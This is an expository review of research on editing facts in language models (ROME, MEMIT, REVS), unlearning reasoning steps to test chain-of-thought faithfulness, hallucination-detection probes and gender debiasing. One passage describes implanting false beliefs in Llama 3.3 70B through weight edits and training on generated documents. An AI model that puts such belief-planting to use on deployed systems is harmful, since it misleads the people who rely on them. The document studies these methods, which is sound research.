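ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Fifteen volunteers found text from models edited with ROME more consistent with the new fact than text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. An edited model may also generate made-up details that fit the new fact.

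A follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), removed the first limit with MEMIT, which computes many edits together and spreads them over several layers, 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. ROME forces the layer to output v\* exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total error over the old and new associations. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8, while ROME, applied one fact at a time, scored 50.3. ROME had done well up to 10 edits but was already deteriorating at 32. MEMIT's edits did affect other facts, lowering the score for similar subjects from 83.5 to 73.7.

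### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME and MEMIT both used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), at Google and the University of North Carolina, tested whether this helps in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, then used ROME to edit it at several layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

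If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing within that range still changed them.

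These figures overstate the case a little. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The poor results at the last layer may account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with paraphrases, similar subjects, another dataset and GPT-2 XL, and found the same thing. They also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning on five editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

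The best result for tracing came from a task called Fact Forcing, which imitates causal tracing as closely as possible. The researchers add noise to the subject, as in the corrupted run, and change the weights until the model gives the true answer despite the noise. With fine-tuning, tracing added about 3 points, a statistically significant but small effect, and editing a model for noisy inputs has no practical use. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

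The two sets of results are compatible because Meng and colleagues averaged over facts to compare places in the model, while Hase and colleagues held the place fixed and compared facts. For example, one fact might trace to layer 5 and another to layer 18, yet editing layer 6 changes both. If most facts resemble the first, average tracing effects and average edit success can both be high in the early-to-middle layers, even though tracing doesn't predict edit success for any particular fact. Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the representation, so a large enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute.

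This is close to the original conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact. But if it is right, tracing a fact doesn't help choose which layer to edit, and a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there before. The finding about tokens is better supported. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed the role of the last subject token and that ROME works better there on average, but say a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence.

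Meng and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply, although Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions. The closest thing to a reply is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), by Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, two of whom had worked on MEMIT. Mamba is a language model without attention heads or MLP layers. They cite the 2023 result as a reason to test edits everywhere rather than only at the locations identified by tracing. ROME worked across a range of early and middle layers in Mamba too, but for two of the three weight matrices they edited, scores fell after about layer 43, roughly in line with their tracing results. These scores are again averages over facts, so they do not address the fact-by-fact result.

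### Edits at random locations

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, went further and asked whether a successful edit is any evidence about location. They started from a method by Kenneth Li and colleagues for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of a seven-billion-parameter model to distinguish true from false answers, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts those heads' activations in the direction of true answers.

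In 16 random draws of 16 heads, the same kind of push worked much less well than it did at the selected heads, and often had no noticeable effect. This suggested that the selected heads were special, but the size and direction of the push came from the same activations as the probes, so the edit may have been poorly suited to heads where the probes were inaccurate.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a small change to the model that favoured truthful answers over false ones and acted only through the chosen heads. This worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as the same training applied to all heads, which would usually count as very strong evidence of localization. But it was often just as effective at the 16 random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found 5 that each matched the full training alone, though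 none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

The experiment covers one model and one behaviour. Truthfulness is a broad tendency that training might be able to influence from almost anywhere, which may not be true of a single fact. The selected heads also did slightly better when the model chose between given answers instead of writing its own. Still, the experiment is a clear counterexample to the inference that a successful edit reveals where the model stores information. A successful edit shows that information written at a location can reach the output, but not that the model kept the original information there or that another location wouldn't do as well.

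The ROME paper compared edits at different locations, which is better evidence than one successful edit. But it used the same editing method at every location, and Wang and Veitch's first comparison shows how a method can favour some locations for reasons unrelated to storage. A convincing test would use the best available edit at each location and show that edits outside the proposed storage location fail.

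### Removing private data and reasoning steps

An edit can be useful even if it doesn't show where a model stores information, and the group has since used edits for other purposes. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) remove private data that a model has memorized. For each email address or number, they choose its two rarest tokens, because nobody can reconstruct the whole without them. They then look for MLP neurons that are strongly active on the prompt and whose output weights promote one of those tokens. They convert each neuron's output weights into a score for every token in the vocabulary, lower the private token's score, and convert the scores back into weights.

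They tested REVS on Llama-3-8B. In their sample, the model had memorized 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses, and they had trained it to memorize 200 sentences containing artificial social security numbers. The overall score combines how thoroughly an edit removes its target with how much other memorized data of the same kind survives. For social security numbers, the score also covers prompts that the method had not used.

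| Data | REVS | Constrained fine-tuning | MEMIT, adapted for removal | Other memorized items kept by REVS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 89.6 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 82.2 |
| Email addresses | 62.4 | 50.3 | 35.4 | 65.7 |
| Web addresses | 44.3 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 30.9 |

REVS had the best overall score on all three, and constrained fine-tuning was the strongest of six alternatives. But results were much weaker on naturally memorized data than on artificial data, and removing some web addresses destroyed more than two-thirds of the others. General knowledge barely changed, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 47.8% to 44.2% after social security numbers were removed, perhaps because both involve digits. REVS was also the best or a close second at resisting attempts to extract the deleted data from the model's internal states, although Ashuach and colleagues had not yet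 used probes to check whether traces remained.

Choosing neurons this way worked better than choosing them at random, so localization can help in practice. By Wang and Veitch's standard, this is not evidence that the chosen neurons store the information, because the random neurons received the same edit rather than the one that would work best for them.

A second project edits weights to test whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, describes how it reached its answer. Earlier tests altered the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed, but a model can recover missing information from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the weights instead. They split the reasoning into sentences and, for one sentence at a time, train the model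 to assign lower probability to that sentence's content words, updating only the second weight matrix of each MLP layer. They then repeat the question and have the model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model relied on that step.

Tutek and colleagues tried the group's earlier editors, ROME and MEMIT, but found them unsuitable for this because both need facts in a fixed format and do badly on paraphrases.

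They tested four models of up to eight billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning at least one step changed the answer for between 22% and 71% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 combinations, this share was higher than in an earlier test that inserts a mistake into the reasoning. Answers to 20 unrelated questions from the same dataset stayed the same at least 94.8% of the time on average, so the edits were fairly precise. When the answer did change, the model's new written reasoning usually supported a different answer, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

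The more thoroughly the model unlearned a step, the more often its answer changed (a correlation of 0.935). Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. This is plausible, but some steps simply state the answer. Making "so the answer is Seattle" less probable could change the answer even if the model had never relied on the argument before it. People's judgments of which steps supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning them.

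The test also applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which excludes questions where writing out the steps changes the answer. If the answer stays the same after unlearning, the result is inconclusive, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have reached the same answer another way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the test, with the same restriction, to reasoning that another method had classified as unfaithful.

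### How deep and lasting the edits are

Successive edits interfere with each other. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as researchers repeatedly edited the same model with either ROME or MEMIT, its recall of facts about similar subjects steadily worsened. The decline was more gradual with MEMIT, and a single bad edit was less likely to ruin the model, but MEMIT's edits did not always succeed.

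CounterFact mostly tests whether a model repeats the new fact when asked about it directly or in other words. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used much harder tests in *Believe It or Not*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 24 false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and checked whether it used them in related tasks, like programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also had the model scrutinize its beliefs and had a second model argue against them.

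For direct weight edits they used AlphaEdit, a more recent method, which did consistently poorly. It often established one aspect or consequence of a false fact without creating a coherent belief, and the edits failed under pressure. Training the model on 40,000 generated documents that assumed the false fact was true worked far better, except for facts that blatantly contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. Probes for truth also tended to classify the facts from these documents as true.

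The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct editing. ROME and AlphaEdit change one association at a time, so the researchers had to break each false fact, a story of several paragraphs, into single-sentence edits. But correcting a real model would also require changing its answers to related questions. If all of a model's knowledge about baking temperatures depended on one stored association, changing that association should have changed the answers about ovens and bakeries as well. AlphaEdit did not change them, which suggests that the relevant knowledge is spread more widely, although a poor choice of edits could produce the same result.

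## Evidence from detecting hallucinations and reducing bias

Detecting hallucinations doesn't depend on localization, because a probe only has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Belinkov's group has built such probes and, separately, has used internal signals to reduce social bias. In both cases the signals help in practice, but they are much less dependable outside the training setting.

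### Reading the tokens of the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base version and one trained to follow instructions. They used ten datasets, including trivia questions, arithmetic problems, film reviews and Winobias. They counted every error as a hallucination, including biased answers and mistakes in reasoning.

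The models answered freely, so a model asked for the capital of Connecticut might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continue from there. Earlier detectors usually read the last token of the response, which may have little to do with the capital, or the last token of the question, which comes before the model produces an answer. Orgad and colleagues instead read the tokens that make the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford". They found these tokens by simple text matching or, when that failed, with a second language model. Their probe is a linear classifier (logistic regression) trained on up to 10,000 of the model's own answers, each labeled right or wrong.

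They measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for the two instruction-following models:

| Detector | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: arithmetic | Llama: trivia | Llama: Winobias | Llama: arithmetic |
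|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

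The detector in the second row uses the scores the model assigns to the tokens it writes, so it needs no training. Using the scores at the exact answer tokens improved this detector too in most cases, which supports the claim that the choice of tokens matters, independently of the probe.

For plain factual questions, the probe's advantage is smaller than the table suggests. On trivia, a simple measure of confidence, the lowest token probability within the exact answer, scored 0.85 for the base version of Mistral, against 0.84 for the trained probe. Both scored 0.82 for the base version of Llama.

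### Transfer between tasks

A company that wants to use such a probe would need to know whether it works on questions unlike its training data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. They counted a reversed signal as a success, replacing an AUROC of 0.3 with 0.7, so no score could fall below 0.5. They also chose the layer and token that worked best for the test dataset. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence for a general signal of truth than it seems, because both choices make transfer look better.

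Even so, the transferred probes rarely did better than the lowest token score in the exact answer. Some transfer did occur among datasets that require similar skills, such as recalling facts or applying common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one. The results are better evidence against a universal signal than for skill-specific ones, because a probe could also fail to transfer if it had learned something that merely accompanies correct answers in one dataset, such as familiarity with the topic.

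### Right answers that the model rarely gives

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, only once, but the probe picked Blaenavon.

For the instruction-following Mistral, using the probe to choose an answer raised accuracy on trivia from 63% to 71%, compared with 67% for taking the most common answer. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 55% to 70%. Accuracy improved most on questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. On trivia questions of this kind, the model's standard answer was right 11% of the time and the probe's choice was right 53% of the time.

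The 53% should be read with caution, because these questions were selected for having a common wrong answer and at least one right one. If a model gives only two different answers to such a question, picking one at random, regardless of how often each appears, will be right half the time. The overall gain is better evidence, but the probe did not help in every case. On trivia, the probe's choices for the base version of Mistral were right 62% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's standard answers. The probe also did worse on questions that the instruction-following Mistral mostly got right, where its choice was correct 89% of the time and the most common answer 99%.

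Orgad and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence of a gap between what a model encodes and what it writes. They suggest that training to predict likely text may favour a common answer over a true one. The experiment shows that representations contain information that could improve some answers, but not that the model had identified the right answer before writing a different one, because the probe learned to recognize right answers from labels the researchers supplied.

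### Errors despite knowledge

The Welsh example differs from a question the model never answers correctly. *Systematization, Analysis, and Mitigation of LLMs Hallucinations* (Barez, Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hallucinations that come from a lack of knowledge from those that occur even though the model has the knowledge. A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source or should decline to answer, while a model that has the fact might only need help using it.

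*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), also from Belinkov's group, introduced a way to find hallucinations in which a model knows the answer but still gets it wrong. Researchers select questions that the model consistently answers correctly, then change the wording around each question and collect the cases in which the answer becomes wrong. Here, a model "knows" an answer if it consistently answers correctly under the original prompt.

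Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* to look for errors that a model makes with confidence. They tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with up to 27 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly in one standard run and five random samples. They then put one of two texts before the question, either one in which a child asks for help with a school project or one that describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a difficult test and contains a few spelling mistakes.

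For most models, the new prompts produced more than 1,000 errors among up to 20,000 known questions. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold, so confident errors were a small fraction of all known questions.

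Instruction training made confidence less informative. With the child's prompt, the base Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its errors. The instruction-following version assigned at least 0.9 to about 20% of its errors. The largest Gemma model was about as confident in its errors as the smaller one, or slightly more so.

Some errors will fall above any confidence threshold unless confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so finding confident errors is not surprising in itself. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under both prompts. For Llama on trivia questions, with confidence measured by token probability, 27% of the questions with a confident error under either prompt had one under both, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. This overlap rules out pure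 noise, but it may only show that a model's confidence on a given question is stable.

The Alice and Bob prompt calls Alice the smarter student, then has Bob answer and adds that he only needs to pass. A model continuing this story could reasonably produce a mediocre student's mistakes. The child's prompt doesn't have this problem, and it also led to confident errors.

Methods that withhold an answer when confidence is low left many of these confident errors in place, almost by definition. In the version published in November 2025, Simhi and colleagues report that existing methods do worse on confident errors than on hallucinations in general, and that their own probe does better than those methods. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up from the group, introduces a separate score for these cases and finds that some methods with good average results fail disproportionately on them. A separate score is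 sensible because users are least likely to question confident errors.

### Truth or recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to hallucination probes. It argues that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and that recall can produce false answers as well as true ones. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may write that he was born there. A model with no information about an obscure person may also name a city, but that guess has little connection to the person.

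Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual statements. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If they changed by more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated with the subject. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then trained detectors to separate each kind from correct answers, with these AUROC scores:

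| Signal | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

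The method in the last row uses Wikipedia page views, without any information from inside the model, yet it detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes. A detector can therefore score well on a mixed set of errors just by identifying obscure subjects. For the most popular subjects, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors, which are harder to detect, made up nearly three in ten errors.

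Training a model to decline such questions had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Two features of the design may sharpen the contrast. First, Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by an internal measure on which correct answers tend to score high, so the associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how they were selected. They acknowledge this for attention, and note that interventions on other parts of the model gave similar results for correct answers and associated errors. Second, their last-token probe reads the final layer, whereas the group's best probe reads the exact answer at whichever layer works best. For the instruction-following Mistral, moving the probe from the end of the question to the exact answer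 had raised the trivia score from 0.76 to 0.85. The same change might help with associated errors, and would test the group's method more fairly.

The transfer results fit the recall explanation fairly well. A probe that detects recall should work across different sets of factual questions but fail on film reviews, which is roughly what Orgad and colleagues found. But recall can't explain the Winobias results. In Winobias, both possible answers are in the sentence and the model doesn't need to remember any facts about them, yet the probe scored 0.92 or more on the instruction-following models. Most likely, probes pick up different signals in different tasks, and much of the signal on factual questions is recall.

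*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with questions about famous and invented people and places. A linear probe separated the famous from the invented almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. Under a strict standard, that model gave correct answers for none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest model did so for 19. Separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. The best probe reached 0.93, but the results varied between models and rested on so few athletes that Brzezinka calls this figure suggestive.

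Other recent papers report high scores for simple probes. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.952 across three models and three datasets, matching or beating twelve more elaborate designs. Most of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average representations of factual and hallucinated examples, and removing it reduced detection to chance. However, the directions from different datasets were close to perpendicular, so a probe trained on one dataset would provide little information about another, which gives a geometric explanation for the failure to transfer. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to a controlled setting with paired factual and hallucinated examples, which is easier than catching a model's errors as it writes.

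*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of simple probes from every layer before the model begins its answer. This gave the best AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Three of the four benchmarks involve judging whether a given statement is true, and only one tests errors in the model's own answers. Training and test examples always came from the same benchmark.

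These results are consistent with those of Cheang and colleagues, because a probe can score 0.95 on one benchmark's mix of errors and still miss most errors that come from a strong false association. The evidence supports using probes where a developer has labelled examples of the same kind of task, and it suggests reporting errors from strong false associations separately. For those errors, Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources. Probes also require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can use them on open models but not on most commercial ones.

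### Gender information after debiasing

Many errors on Winobias come from stereotypes about professions, which links the hallucination work to the group's studies of bias. Letting the probe choose among 30 answers raised the instruction-following Llama's accuracy on Winobias from 75% to 83%. This improves the choice of answer but leaves the model as biased as before, whereas debiasing tries to change the model itself.

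In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) examined how debiasing changes a model internally. They trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, to predict people's occupations from short biographies and to identify whom a pronoun refers to. They debiased it by altering the training data, for example by deleting gendered words or balancing the number of men and women in each occupation. They then compared how differently the model treated men and women in its task with how much gender information its representations contained.

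For the internal measurement, they used Voita and Titov's code-length probe, which shows how easily a classifier can extract gender. They compared it with a version of a standard association test, which checks whether male and female words have representations closer to different concepts, such as career and family. The code-length probe was the better indicator of whether debiasing had changed the model's behaviour.

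Probing also revealed superficial debiasing, in which a model's decisions become fairer but gender remains easy to extract from its internal layers. To test whether this matters, the researchers froze those layers and retrained only the final classification layer on the original data. Bias could return because the frozen layers still held the information needed to produce it. This is a practical concern for anyone who adapts a debiased model to a new task. However, not every trace of gender is harmful, since a model needs gender information to interpret "she" correctly, and a probe cannot distinguish legitimate uses from unfair ones.

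### Debiasing without demographic labels

Many debiasing methods require a label for the gender or race of the person in each training example. These labels are expensive, often private, and limited to the groups that someone thought to record. Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *BLIND*, replace them with a signal from the model's own training:

1. The main model reads an example and predicts its label, such as a person's occupation.
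2. A small auxiliary classifier reads the main model's representation of that example and estimates the probability, s, that the main model will be right.
3. The training procedure multiplies the example's loss, the penalty that drives learning, by (1 − s)^γ, where γ controls the strength of the effect.

If γ is 2, an example with s = 0.9 keeps 1% of its normal weight, while one with s = 0.5 keeps 25%. Examples with high s get less weight because, when a small classifier can predict success, the main model may be relying on a shortcut, such as labeling a biography "nurse" mainly because the person is a woman. The model then learns more from examples in which the shortcut fails.

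Orgad and Belinkov tested BLIND for gender bias in classifying occupations and racial bias in classifying the sentiment of tweets. It reduced bias in both tasks and was competitive with methods that use demographic labels, sometimes outperforming them. Its weakness is that it assumes easy examples are biased. A biography that mentions years of hospital nursing is easy to classify because it describes relevant experience, and giving it less weight may reduce accuracy without making the model fairer. Researchers also still need demographic labels for some test data to check whether the method worked.

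Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) introduce DAFair, another method for reducing bias without demographic labels, in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*. They write a few texts that typify each social group, then add a training penalty that pushes the representation of every example to be equally similar to each group's texts. Across two tasks and two models, DAFair worked better than earlier methods that also do without them. Unlike BLIND, it requires the researcher to name the groups in advance. Equal similarity to a few texts also doesn't guarantee that gender is hard to extract, so the 2022 test for superficial debiasing would be a useful check.

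These debiasing experiments used models far smaller than current ones, trained for tasks with a fixed set of right answers. BLIND needs such answers because its auxiliary classifier has to learn what counts as success. A chatbot's reference letter or career advice has no single correct version, and it may be biased in its tone or in what it leaves out. Applying BLIND to such text would require a new definition of success, and one based on human ratings could carry the raters' biases into the training.
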